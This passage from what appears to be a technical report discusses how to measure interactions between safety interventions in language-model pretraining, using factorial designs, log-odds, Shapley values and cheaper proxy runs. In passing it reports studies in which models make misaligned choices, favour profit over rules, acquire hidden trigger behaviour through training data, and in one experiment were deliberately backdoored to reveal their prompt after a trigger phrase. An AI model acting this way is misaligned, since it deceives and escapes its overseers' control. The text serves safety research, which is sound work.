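Six of the ten two-factor interactions were larger than Sengupta's noise margin of ±0.0043. The figures below are halved interactions, averaged over the two seeds. A positive figure means the two changes do less good together.

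| Interaction | Average | Its alias |
|---|---|---|
| Muon and hybrid | +0.0122 | Gate, normalization and experts |
| Gate and Muon | +0.0116 | Normalization, experts and hybrid |
| Normalization and experts | −0.0111 | Gate, Muon and hybrid |
| Muon and experts | −0.0092 | Gate, normalization and hybrid |
| Gate and experts | −0.0068 | Muon, normalization and hybrid |
| Gate and normalization | −0.0052 | Muon, experts and hybrid |

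All six had the same sign with both seeds. If the aliases are negligible, Muon reduces loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid and 0.038 with it. Muon would be worth using either way, and Sengupta concludes that the large gains mostly combine.

The gate is an example of what a study that tests one change at a time can miss. Adding it alone to the baseline reduced loss by 0.019, about as much as normalization did on average, but its average effect across the 16 configurations was close to zero. That average doesn't justify removing the gate from the best model, which had all five changes and the lowest loss with both seeds, because the design did not include the same model without the gate.

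The gate's results also suggest that interactions among three or more changes were not negligible. If they were, the gate's effect on its own would equal its main effect minus its four halved interactions. For the first seed, this is

0.0021 − (0.0108 − 0.0063 − 0.0073 + 0.0042) = +0.0007

The measured effect was −0.019. The gap of about 0.020 is roughly four times the standard error expected from run-to-run noise, so some of the interactions in the table may be partly or wholly due to their aliases. Training some configurations from the other half would settle this, but running more seeds would not.

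The noise estimate changed greatly once Sengupta repeated the runs. With one seed, Sengupta couldn't measure noise directly and first used Lenth's method, which infers noise from the effects by assuming that most of them are really zero. It sets aside the largest effects, takes the median size of the rest and multiplies it by 1.5. This gave an effect's standard error as 0.0102. With 16 runs, that standard error is σ/2, so σ appeared to be about 0.020.

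Comparing repeated runs of the same configurations gave a σ of 0.0036. The first estimate was too high because many of the effects it assumed to be zero were real. Only experts, Muon and the hybrid stood out from noise under that estimate, but normalization and several interactions also did with the lower σ.

A safety study is unlikely to be this precise. The effect of experts was about 27 times the run-to-run noise, whereas a 10-point change in ASR would be only about three times the noise that Chang and colleagues measured. The same mistake is still possible, so a developer who uses a single-run factorial should repeat at least some configurations before dismissing the smaller effects.

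### Published factorials of safety data

No published study appears to have pretrained models on every combination of rephrasing, refusal data and tags. A few come close in some respect.

The released SafeLM checkpoints include a two-by-two comparison of refusals and tags, though one of the four models seems to have had different instruction tuning. Sam and colleagues tested only some combinations of start time and tagging, and they always used rephrasing and refusals together, so their results can't separate the effects of those two.

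Other experiments have crossed different factors. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports unsafe answers and over-refusal for all 60 combinations of three safety fine-tuning settings, including the number of passes over the data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) covers pretraining data, in a small artificial setting. The experimenters varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, then fine-tuned the models to misbehave on one narrow task and measured how often they misbehaved elsewhere. Raising the share from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the rate when the task was hard, from about 7% to 15%, but made little difference when the task was easy, with rates between 15% and 18%. The effect of the pretraining data therefore depended on the fine-tuning task, an interaction that a study with only one such task would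 miss.

The nearest thing to a factorial of safety data at a realistic scale comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied what the models read about AI. One intervention filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent nonhumans. The other added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations, amounting to about 1% of the training tokens. The test asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, and these are the shares of misaligned choices:

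| | No added documents | Added documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 4.2% |

The documents have a main effect of −31.1 points on misaligned choices, and the filter has a main effect of −9.4. The filter cut misaligned choices by 13.8 points without the documents and 5.0 points with them, an interaction of +8.8. However, it cut them by a larger proportion when the documents were present.

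The documents described situations similar to those in the test questions, which could have inflated their effect. But adding the documents to unfiltered data still cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on separate questions for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents.

Each cell in the table comes from a single pretrained model, and the published error bars cover only variation across eight ways of presenting the questions. The unfiltered model also started from a checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues had already pretrained, so differences between the two projects could affect its score. If scores from separate training runs had a standard deviation of 3 points, each main effect would have a standard error of 3 points and the interaction would have one of 6. The effect of the documents would then be about ten standard errors and that of the filter about three, but the interaction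 would be about 1.5 and could easily be due to chance.

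## Measuring how interventions change each other's effects

A factorial experiment estimates each interaction, but the estimates can be hard to interpret. Two interventions may seem to overlap when their effects are measured in percentage points, but seem to reinforce each other when the same effects are measured as proportional changes. Later training can also turn a harmful intervention into a helpful one.

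### Redundancy, synergy and reversal

Suppose that a model has an ASR of 40%, and that either of two interventions alone lowers it to 30%. If their effects simply add up, a model with both will have an ASR of 20%. Other results are possible:

| ASR with both | Effect of adding one to the other | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 points | No interaction |
| 28% | −2 points | Redundancy |
| 10% | −20 points | Synergy |
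| 35% | +5 points | Reversal |

Refusal dialogues and moral-education articles are likely to be redundant, whereas SafeBeam and the harmfulness tag are likely to show synergy.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found an extreme case of synergy in fine-tuning. They trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing a name that appeared only with the original 5,000. Ordinary lists alone had no such effect. Testing each dataset separately would therefore have suggested that both were harmless.

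### How the scale can create or remove an interaction

An experiment by Tice and colleagues shows how much the choice of scale matters. They crossed a filter that removed discussion of AI with added documents about well-behaved AI. They trained every model on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The keyword filter removed 9.3% of the web documents, including many neutral ones about machine learning. The researchers replaced the removed documents by repeating ones that had passed the filter.

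The added documents were news stories, research papers, plot summaries and other texts. Tice and colleagues generated an average of 2,815 documents for each of 2,671 test questions, and none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

Recall that, on the questions with matching documents, the rates of misaligned choices were 44.7% with neither intervention, 30.9% with the filter and 9.2% with the documents. If the effects add up in percentage points, the model with both should score

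30.9 + 9.2 − 44.7 = −4.6%

which is impossible. The same calculation in log-odds, the scale used earlier for the SafeLM results, gives

−0.80 − 2.29 + 0.21 = −2.88

To turn log-odds of x back into a rate, calculate 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The prediction is then 5.3%, close to the actual 4.2%.

The direction of the interaction depends on the scale:

| Scale | Filter's effect without the documents | Filter's effect with the documents | Apparent interaction |
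|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −13.8 | −5.0 | Redundancy |
| Share of misaligned choices removed | 31% | 54% | Synergy |
| Log-odds | −0.59 | −0.84 | Slight synergy |

The evidence for synergy in log-odds is weak. The interaction is −0.25, and its standard error would be about 0.3 even if the only noise came from the eight ways of presenting each question. The direction of the interaction also varies across other tests of the same pretraining recipes. The last two rows below come from models that Tice and colleagues had turned into assistants, tested with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model).

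| Test | Neither | Filter | Documents | Both, predicted in points | Both, predicted in log-odds | Both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with matching documents | 44.7% | 30.9% | 9.2% | −4.6% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Textbook questions | 39.6% | 21.7% | 5.9% | −12.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Matching questions after post-training, no system prompt | 34.9% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
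| Matching questions after post-training, prompt asking for honesty and harmlessness | 33.5% | 27.7% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.2% | 7.3% |

Adding the effects in percentage points predicts too low a rate every time. The log-odds predictions are closer, with some too high and others too low. The filter and the documents therefore seem to work roughly independently in log-odds. Their combined reduction in percentage points is smaller than the sum of their separate reductions mostly because the second intervention starts from a lower rate.

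Judging by the absolute reduction in misaligned choices, Tice and colleagues conclude that the filter adds too little benefit to justify its complexity and the risk of losing useful data. Before post-training, the filter prevented 50 misaligned choices per thousand when the documents were already in place, compared with 138 without them. The smaller reduction still halved the rate, which might matter to a developer who needs it to be as low as possible. However, the benefit shrank to 20 per thousand after post-training with the system prompt, and without the prompt the filtered model did slightly worse.

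Percentage points are usually the right scale for deciding whether an intervention is worth adopting, because they measure how many failures it prevents. Log-odds are more useful for predicting its effect on a model with a different starting failure rate. A developer should choose the main scale before seeing the results, because in any two-by-two comparison where each intervention helps with or without the other, some scale makes the interaction disappear. Publishing all four rates lets readers calculate the interaction on other scales.

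If an intervention lowers the ASR in one setting and raises it in another, this reversal remains on any scale that keeps higher rates above lower ones.

### Rates near zero

When the attack success rate is already 4%, no intervention can cut it by more than four percentage points. Any intervention added at that stage will look redundant if its effect is measured in percentage points, even if it would have worked well alone.

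Log-odds have no such floor, but they magnify noise at low rates. A fall from 2% to 1% and a fall from 50% to 33% are both changes of about 0.7 in log-odds. With 400 prompts, the first is a fall from eight successful attacks to four, and its standard error is about 0.6. If no attacks succeed, the log-odds are infinite. Analysts often add half a success and half a failure to each count, but the size of the interaction then depends heavily on that adjustment. It is better to use a harder test on which even the safest model sometimes fails.

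The floor can be above zero. If a judge wrongly marks 3% of refusals as compliance, a model that refuses everything will have an ASR of 3%. On a four-option test of harmful knowledge, the floor is 25%, the score expected from guessing. On the two-option questions from Tice and colleagues, guessing would score 50%, and the model with neither intervention scored close to that.

### Effects that later training reverses

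*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that the best pretraining data can depend on what is done to the model after pretraining. The researchers pretrained models with about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum with a lot of abusive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

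They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful answers. Another was steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it writes. They also tried supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. An automated tool scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 100. These are the average scores on one set of 3,000 prompts:

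| Later step | No toxic data | 10% toxic data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | −3.0 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | −20.0 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | −17.2 |

Toxic data made the base model more toxic, but it made the model less toxic after every later step. The pattern was the same with a second set of prompts. Developers who tested only base models would therefore remove the toxic posts, but testing after DPO would lead them to keep some.

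The same strong steering harmed general language ability more in the model trained on toxic data, raising its prediction error to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other model. But with medium steering, the model trained on toxic data had an error of 2.85 and a toxicity score of only 8.2, while the other model scored 19.8 at nearly the same error. The lower toxicity therefore does not come merely from steering one model harder.

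Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later steps can then suppress without disturbing much else. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained on 25% toxic data than from those of a model trained on none. Their hypothesis explains the steering results well, but it is less clear why DPO should also benefit.

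The result has some limits. The gain from supervised fine-tuning is small, and the 10% mixture was the best for steering on the same test. The models with toxic data also trained for longer, because the researchers added the posts to a fixed amount of clean text. Training another model with the same amount of extra clean text would test whether this mattered. Toxicity also differs from compliance with harmful requests. Under an automated jailbreak attack, the attack success rate with strong steering was 46% for the model trained without toxic data and 38.5% for the model trained with it. With 200 prompts, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors.

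Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal with documents in which AI systems behave badly. They put these documents into a separate model's pretraining data, then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table gives the share of misaligned choices:

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, prompt asking for honesty and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
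| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| With documents about misaligned AI | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| With documents about aligned AI | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by 6.1 points before post-training but lowered it by 8.0 to 12.6 points afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that this reversal may come from the mechanism Li and colleagues proposed, in which a model that has learned to represent bad behavior may be easier to train away from it.

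The evidence for this reversal is weaker than for the reversal with toxic data, because only one model was pretrained with each recipe. The unfiltered model also picked answers by their position more than the other models did. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so picking by position pulls a score toward 50% and may have made the unfiltered model look worse. The reversal also did not occur when the documents appeared only late in training, as that model still made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model after post-training.

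Even so, documents about aligned AI gave much lower rates at every stage. Documents about misaligned AI did better than the unfiltered data, but that is no reason for a developer to choose them over documents about aligned AI.

Later training can also erase a benefit. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on narrowly harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, all the models began to misbehave more broadly, and the documents about aligned AI gave no consistent protection. The benefit of those documents did survive further training on harmless programming and multiple-choice data.

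Small changes in later data can also matter. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used midtraining documents to teach a model to put a set of rules ahead of profit. The model followed the rules in 90% of test cases after fine-tuning on examples that fitted both aims, but in only 13% when 2% of the examples favored profit. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes adding the documents from Tice and colleagues to the midtraining of a larger model. After reasoning training, the versions midtrained on documents about aligned AI and about misaligned AI behaved similarly in most of the more realistic tests.

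### Filters and post-training safeguards

*Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering out dangerous biology by O'Brien and colleagues, tested combinations of filtering at two stages of training and safeguards added after training. The strict filter removed everything that matched the keyword list, and the looser one removed only matches that a classifier also flagged. The researchers trained a model with each of the four combinations of strict and loose filtering in pretraining and midtraining, plus an unfiltered model. Harmful knowledge here means the average score on two question sets, where guessing would give 25%.

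| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Harmful knowledge | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Loose | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Loose | Strict | 31.0% | 56.2% |
| Loose | Loose | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The unfiltered model scored 14.7 points above chance, and all four filtered models lost about nine of those points. Switching from loose to strict filtering in midtraining lowered the harmful knowledge score by 0.5 points after a strict pretraining filter and raised it by 0.5 after a loose one. With one model per combination, neither change is distinguishable from noise. On one of the two question sets, all the filtered models scored between 24% and 27%, so stricter filtering could hardly have lowered their scores further.

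None of these models had a filter at only one stage, so the results can't show whether filtering midtraining alone would have been enough. Testing that would take much less compute than repeating all of pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues also took the unfiltered model and two of the filtered ones and tested each with no safeguard and with two versions of circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. In general terms, they found the following:

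| Test of harmful knowledge | Filter alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Protects | Protects | About as good as either alone |
| Questions after further training on related biology | Protects well | Protects less well | At best slightly better than the filter |
| Questions with the answer in an accompanying text | Does not protect | Protects | Protects |

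The filter also kept working after further training on harmless text, whereas circuit breaking soon failed.

O'Brien and colleagues fairly call the two methods complementary, but that does not mean there is synergy between them. On ordinary questions they are largely redundant, and in the other two tests one method provides most of the protection. Using both is worthwhile because they protect against different threats. If a study scored each model only by its worst result across these tests, the same data would look like synergy, because either method alone leaves a gap that the other fills. No model, including those using both methods, withstood an attack that combined further training with access to the relevant text.

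Filtering may limit what a model knows without making it less willing to give harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues tested two SafeLM models, one pretrained on raw data and one on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and was much more vulnerable to one kind of prompting attack. Circuit breaking worked on both models. The researchers suggest that filtering works when a harmful answer requires precise information that the model never learned, but not when it requires only a certain attitude or style. This explanation would reconcile their biology results with Li and colleagues' finding that some toxic text can be useful. However, a comparison of two small models is limited evidence for a general rule.

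### Dividing credit between interventions

When interventions interact, the effect of each depends on which others are used, so the most informative report gives an intervention's effect in each setting. For example, documents about aligned AI cut misaligned choices by 35.5 points when added to an unfiltered corpus and by 26.7 points when added to a filtered one. A developer can then use the figure that matches their corpus.

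Sometimes a developer needs one number for each intervention, for example to summarize which parts of a recipe did most of the work. Shapley values, which come from game theory, provide this by averaging over every order of addition. With two interventions there are two orders:

| Order | Credit to the filter | Credit to the documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then documents | −13.8 | −26.7 | −40.5 |
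| Documents, then filter | −5.0 | −35.5 | −40.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −9.4 | −31.1 | −40.5 |

The documents receive 77% of the credit, or 75% when it is calculated in log-odds. The choice of scale makes little difference to their share, even though it changes the direction of the interaction.

For n interventions, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of interventions that does not include i, s is the number of interventions in S, and v is the result for a model trained with S. The sum covers every S, including the empty set. The Shapley values of all the interventions add up to the difference between the full recipe's result and the baseline's.

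With two interventions, the Shapley values equal the main effects from a full factorial. With more, they are still equal if there are no interactions among three or more interventions. If a developer can safely ignore those interactions, they can use the main effects from a 16-run, five-factor design as Shapley values, without training all 32 combinations. Otherwise, calculating the Shapley values exactly requires training every combination, including ones nobody would want to use.

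An average can make very different situations look the same. In these invented examples, two interventions together cut the ASR by 20 points:

| Situation | Effect of each alone | Effect of both | Shapley value of each | ASR increase if one is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −10 | −20 | −10 | 10 points |
| Redundant | −20 | −20 | −10 | None |
| Synergistic | 0 | −20 | −10 | 20 points |

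The Shapley values are identical in all three cases, even though a developer could drop either of the redundant interventions without making the model less safe, but would lose the whole benefit by dropping one of the synergistic pair.

Averages are even less informative when an effect changes sign. In the toxicity experiment, the 4chan posts raised toxicity by 8.1 points without DPO and lowered it by 11.4 with it. Their Shapley value averages these effects to a cut of about 1.7 points, which makes them look almost irrelevant. DPO's Shapley value is a cut of 12.3 points, but DPO lowered toxicity by only 2.5 points in the clean model and by 22.1 in the one trained with toxic data.

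Shapley values also depend on how the developer divides the recipe into parts. Suppose refusal data and rephrasing are fully redundant, so each gets 10 of the 20 points of credit. If the developer then splits the refusal data into refusal dialogues and moral-education articles, and either alone gives the full benefit, each of the three parts gets 6.7 points. Rephrasing loses a third of its credit, although no model or test result has changed.

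## Using smaller, shorter or shared training runs

A full factorial experiment or a set of Shapley values can require dozens of pretrained models, and few developers can afford to train that many at full size. Developers can save compute by training smaller models, branching several short runs from one checkpoint, or putting several experiments into a single run. Each method leaves out part of what happens in a full run, and an intervention's effect may depend on that part.

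### Small models and the learning rate

The usual way to compare pretraining datasets with little compute is to train a small model on each one with identical settings and see which does best. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this predicts the results of larger target models. It compares 23 data recipes that differ in their sources, quality filters and how strictly they remove duplicate text. The small models had 70 to 125 million parameters, and the largest target models had 1 billion. The researchers tuned each target model's training settings to its dataset, as developers normally do before a large run.

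With standard settings, the rankings of recipes from small and large models had a correlation below 0.75. Picking from the small models' top few recipes could leave the large model with a loss more than 0.25 above that of the best available recipe.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, caused much of the trouble. Wang and colleagues trained the same 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a widely used web corpus, and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it, using two similar learning rates. DCLM did better at the lower rate and the deduplicated version at the higher one. When they cut the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, the rank correlation between the 125-million-parameter model's results and those of a tuned 1-billion-parameter model rose above 0.95.

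A simplified account of a single training step suggests why. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient of the loss on the training text, v the gradient of the loss on the validation text, and H a matrix describing how the validation loss curves. A Taylor expansion gives

change in validation loss ≈ −η(v·g) + ½η²(gᵀHg)

The first term, alignment, measures how much a step that improves predictions on the training text also improves them on the validation text. The second term corrects for curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate.

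Suppose recipe A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature gᵀHg of 300, while recipe B has 0.9 and 100. At a learning rate of 0.0001, A reduces the loss by 0.0000985 and B by 0.0000895, so A looks better. The ranking flips at a learning rate of 0.001, and at 0.002 B reduces the loss by 0.0016 compared with 0.0014 for A.

At a very low learning rate, the ranking therefore depends almost entirely on alignment. Wang and colleagues found that this ranking closely matches the one from tuned models. They also proved a related result for random-feature models, which are much simpler than language models. For language models, the evidence is experimental and covers only training that uses each document once.

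### Whether small models can show refusals

Wang and colleagues measured loss and accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks. Measuring an attack success rate (ASR) requires a model that can follow a request well enough to comply or refuse.

Developers can use small models trained at ordinary learning rates to choose data changes for larger ones. Li and colleagues inserted safety reflections into pretraining text and tested models with 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. At every size, models with reflections in both pretraining and post-training resisted attacks better than those with reflections only in post-training or not at all. A developer who tested only the smallest size would have chosen the right method but overestimated how much it helps larger models recognize unsafe text. That advantage narrowed as the models grew, because larger models learned more of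 this skill from post-training alone.

Nobody appears to have measured refusals at very low learning rates such as 10⁻⁵. Li and colleagues trained 135-million-parameter models in their artificial world of drugs and side effects at a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻³, 500 times as high. A model trained at 10⁻⁵ learns much less from the same text and may not write answers coherent enough for a judge to assess.

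A developer could instead measure the probability that such a model assigns to a fixed refusal and to a fixed harmful answer. But by the Taylor argument, this measure would mostly favor training text that resembles the refusals. It could miss indirect benefits, such as toxic posts making later training more effective.

A very low learning rate should also hide interactions between data changes. Suppose refusal dialogues contribute r to the training gradient and rephrased text contributes p, so that g = r + p. The alignment term then splits into −η(v·r) and −η(v·p), which add up. The two data changes interact only through η²(rᵀHp), which is part of the curvature term. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts the separate effects to a tenth but the interaction to a hundredth. Interactions can also build up over many steps, but probably not much in a model whose weights have barely moved. The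 low-rate method is therefore better for checking how a data change affects general prediction than for a factorial study of safety.

### How well results carry over to larger models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, covering 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. In about 80% of pairs of recipes, the one that ranked higher at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes predicted the better recipe no more accurately for the same compute.

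If scores are roughly normally distributed, getting 80% of pairs right corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.8, and getting about 90% right corresponds to 0.95. The two studies therefore roughly agree about ordinary learning rates. But Magnusson and colleagues did not tune the large models to each dataset, so their 80% may be too optimistic for a developer who does.

For small models, the probability given to the correct answer was often a better guide than accuracy, which changes only when the top-ranked answer changes. With such measures, several benchmarks became more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the target compute, but others remained hard to predict even from much larger runs. Refusals could be easy or hard to predict, so a developer should record the probability of a refusal as well as the attack success rate (ASR).

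Run-to-run noise makes these predictions less accurate, as it does comparisons between models of the same size. Small models take little compute to train, so researchers can reduce this noise by training them with many seeds. However, extra seeds don't correct for effects that change with model size.

*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) gives a condition for when the ranking of two options reverses between model sizes. Suppose option b beats option a by m at the small size, and moving to the larger size helps a more than b by d. The ranking reverses if d is greater than m. More small runs improve the estimate of m, but estimating d requires runs at a second size. In one experiment, repeating Wikipedia-derived text 36 times instead of 24 gave a lower loss at 35 million parameters but a clearly higher loss at 80 million. The same kind of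 reversal could occur with refusal dialogues, which are scarce enough that a developer might repeat them.

A filter can also help a small model but hurt a larger one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of raw web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. At 15 million parameters, models trained on four of the filtered versions had a lower loss than those trained on the raw text, and longer training seemed unlikely to change this. At 330 million parameters or more, the raw text gave the lowest loss after enough passes over the data. The study tested quality filters and measured loss, so the results don't show how filtering affects refusals. But a small proxy model could similarly understate how much a safety filter reduces a larger model's general ability.

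Some effects on behavior may not appear in small models. Baines and colleagues wrote midtraining documents about a set of rules. The documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any of the three doses tried, up to 50 million tokens. In larger models, they raised compliance with two rules that the later fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Compliance rose from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 53% in one with about 110 billion. The two larger models came from different developers, so size may not explain the whole difference between them. A developer who tested only the small model would have dropped the intervention.

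Rankings of fine-tuning data from small models also sometimes hold and sometimes reverse in larger models. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranked seven data recipes with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 17 of the 21 pairs kept their order at 7 billion parameters.

A developer who uses small models to study safety interventions can take these precautions:

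1. Train every configuration at two sizes, with several seeds at each, and put all the models through the same post-training.
2. Repeat a few configurations at higher and lower learning rates. If an effect changes sign, treat it as unresolved.
3. Compare each main effect and interaction across the two sizes, not just the ranking of whole recipes. A reliable ranking can hide a wrong estimate for one component.
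4. Train a few configurations at full size. Include a pair that differs only in the intervention whose effect changed most between the two small sizes.

### Branching from a shared checkpoint

A developer can also keep the model at full size and shorten the part of training that differs. They pretrain one model normally, save a checkpoint, and continue training several copies of it on different data. The developer has to run the earlier training only once, and comparisons between the copies are more precise because they all share the random variation from that training. However, the results may apply only to that checkpoint, so it is worth repeating the most important comparison from a second pretraining run.

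Reflection used short training runs, with smaller models and fewer tokens, to choose data for midtraining. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, each run combined 50% of an established mixture with 50% of the new source. Such a large share makes a source's effect easier to see, but it could mislead when the source is safety data. For example, refusal dialogues that make up half of the training text might cause over-refusal that would not occur at 1%.

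Tice and colleagues used branching to find out when documents about well-behaved AI have the most effect. One model had these documents throughout pretraining and midtraining. Another started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the unfiltered baseline and had them only in midtraining, which was the last 9% of training. A third had ordinary midtraining followed by an extra billion tokens, half of them from the documents and half repeated from midtraining. The table shows the share of misaligned choices:

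| When the documents appeared | Document tokens | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, prompt asking for honesty and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Extra final stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Before post-training, the models that saw the documents latest in training made the fewest misaligned choices. After post-training, the model that saw them throughout did best, although the model that saw them only in the final stage nearly matched it with one-eleventh as many documents. A developer who tested the models only before post-training would have misjudged which schedule works best after it.

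The finer differences are uncertain because only one model was trained on each schedule. When Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered data, the final-stage model did best after post-training without a system prompt, at 11.9%, compared with 15.6% for the model that saw the documents throughout training and 20.4% for the one that saw them only in midtraining. The final-stage models were also trained on a billion more tokens than the baseline. A control model trained on an extra billion ordinary tokens would show whether this mattered.

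As such a control, Baines and colleagues gave one copy of each model the same amount of unrelated text in midtraining, then put every copy through the same later training. They also used branches to separate the effects of two parts of their intervention. For the two rules missing from fine-tuning, they replaced documents showing models obeying the rules with an equal number of tokens describing such obedience. The benefit shrank in both models tested, so the demonstrations had contributed something the descriptions did not. A developer could separate the effects of refusal dialogues and moral-education articles in the same way.

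Branches are also useful for comparing several versions of an intervention. Tice and colleagues added either their documents or stories about virtuous AI characters in midtraining, and found the stories much less effective. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares several kinds of midtraining meant to limit the harm from later training on risky advice. One version had a misalignment rate of 21% on that kind of advice, compared with 49% for its matching baseline. A prompt-based method did better than that on the same test, which is a reason to include an alternative that needs little compute among the branches.

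### Changing a stretch of past training

Branching can also test whether particular documents contributed to a behavior. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a method that replays part of a model's training with some documents changed:

1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the behavior at a certain checkpoint.
2. Search the text it trained on just before that checkpoint for documents that might be responsible.
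3. Edit or replace those documents.
4. Go back to the previous checkpoint and train again on the changed text, keeping everything else in the same order.
5. Compare the new checkpoint with the original one on the chosen questions.

The developer needs the optimizer's saved state as well as the model's weights. The optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, and losing them would change training even if the data stayed the same.

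Nadkarni and colleagues used this method to study factual knowledge and gender bias. In one case they started from the idea that a model learns a fact from documents that mention both its subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris". They found that existing ways of finding relevant documents don't fully explain what a model knows or how it is biased. They also point out that a measurable change shows the edited property is a cause, but not that it is the only one.

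To apply this to safety, a developer could choose harmful requests that the model began to refuse between two checkpoints, then repeat the training between them with the refusal dialogues replaced. The model will have refused some of these requests by chance, and it may comply with them after any retraining. The developer would therefore need to compare this run with one that replaces the same number of unrelated documents instead. Repeating the training on the original data would also show how much the result varies by chance or because of different hardware.

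### What a late branch cannot test

A late branch estimates the effect of adding data late in training, which can be the opposite of the effect of adding it from the start. For example, when Tice and colleagues included documents about misaligned AI throughout training, the rate of misaligned choices after post-training fell. But with no system prompt, the rate was 9.7 points higher than the unfiltered model's when the documents were added only in midtraining, and 10.8 points higher when they were added only in the final stage. Each result comes from one model, but both late branches showed an increase.

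Tags may have a similar problem. A branch that introduces tags in the last tenth of training could make them look less useful than they would be in a full run, since SafeBeam usually worked best with early starts in the study by Sam and colleagues.

Late branches are even less suitable for testing filters. If the original model has already trained on harmful text, filtering the rest of the data shows only the effect of a late filter. It can't show how a model would behave if it had never trained on the harmful text, or whether refusal data works differently in such a model. Testing either requires separate pretraining runs with and without the filter. The developer can then branch each run to test several late additions, which takes much less compute than pretraining a model for every combination of filter and addition.

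The learning rate complicates these comparisons. It usually falls toward zero by the end of training, so new text added then would hardly change the model. Tice and colleagues raised it back to three quarters of its peak for both midtraining and the extra final stage. A late intervention may therefore seem to have a large effect partly because little training follows it. To check, a developer can start branches at several points, such as 50%, 75% and 90% of pretraining, and continue each to the end with the same total amount of new text. If the effect changes steadily with the starting point, the late branch is a poor substitute for a full run.

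### Several experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced the cost by running ten experiments in a single pretraining run. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 210 billion tokens. In one experiment, they added text about fictional entities and later asked the model questions about them. In another, they leaked the answers to some benchmark questions and measured how much this raised the model's scores. In a third, they planted text that taught the model to reveal its prompt after a trigger phrase. Together, the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the training data.

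Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five gave the same general findings. The experiments hardly changed the model's general ability. It scored 55.15% on 10,000 unrelated questions, compared with 55.51% for an equivalent model trained without the experiments.

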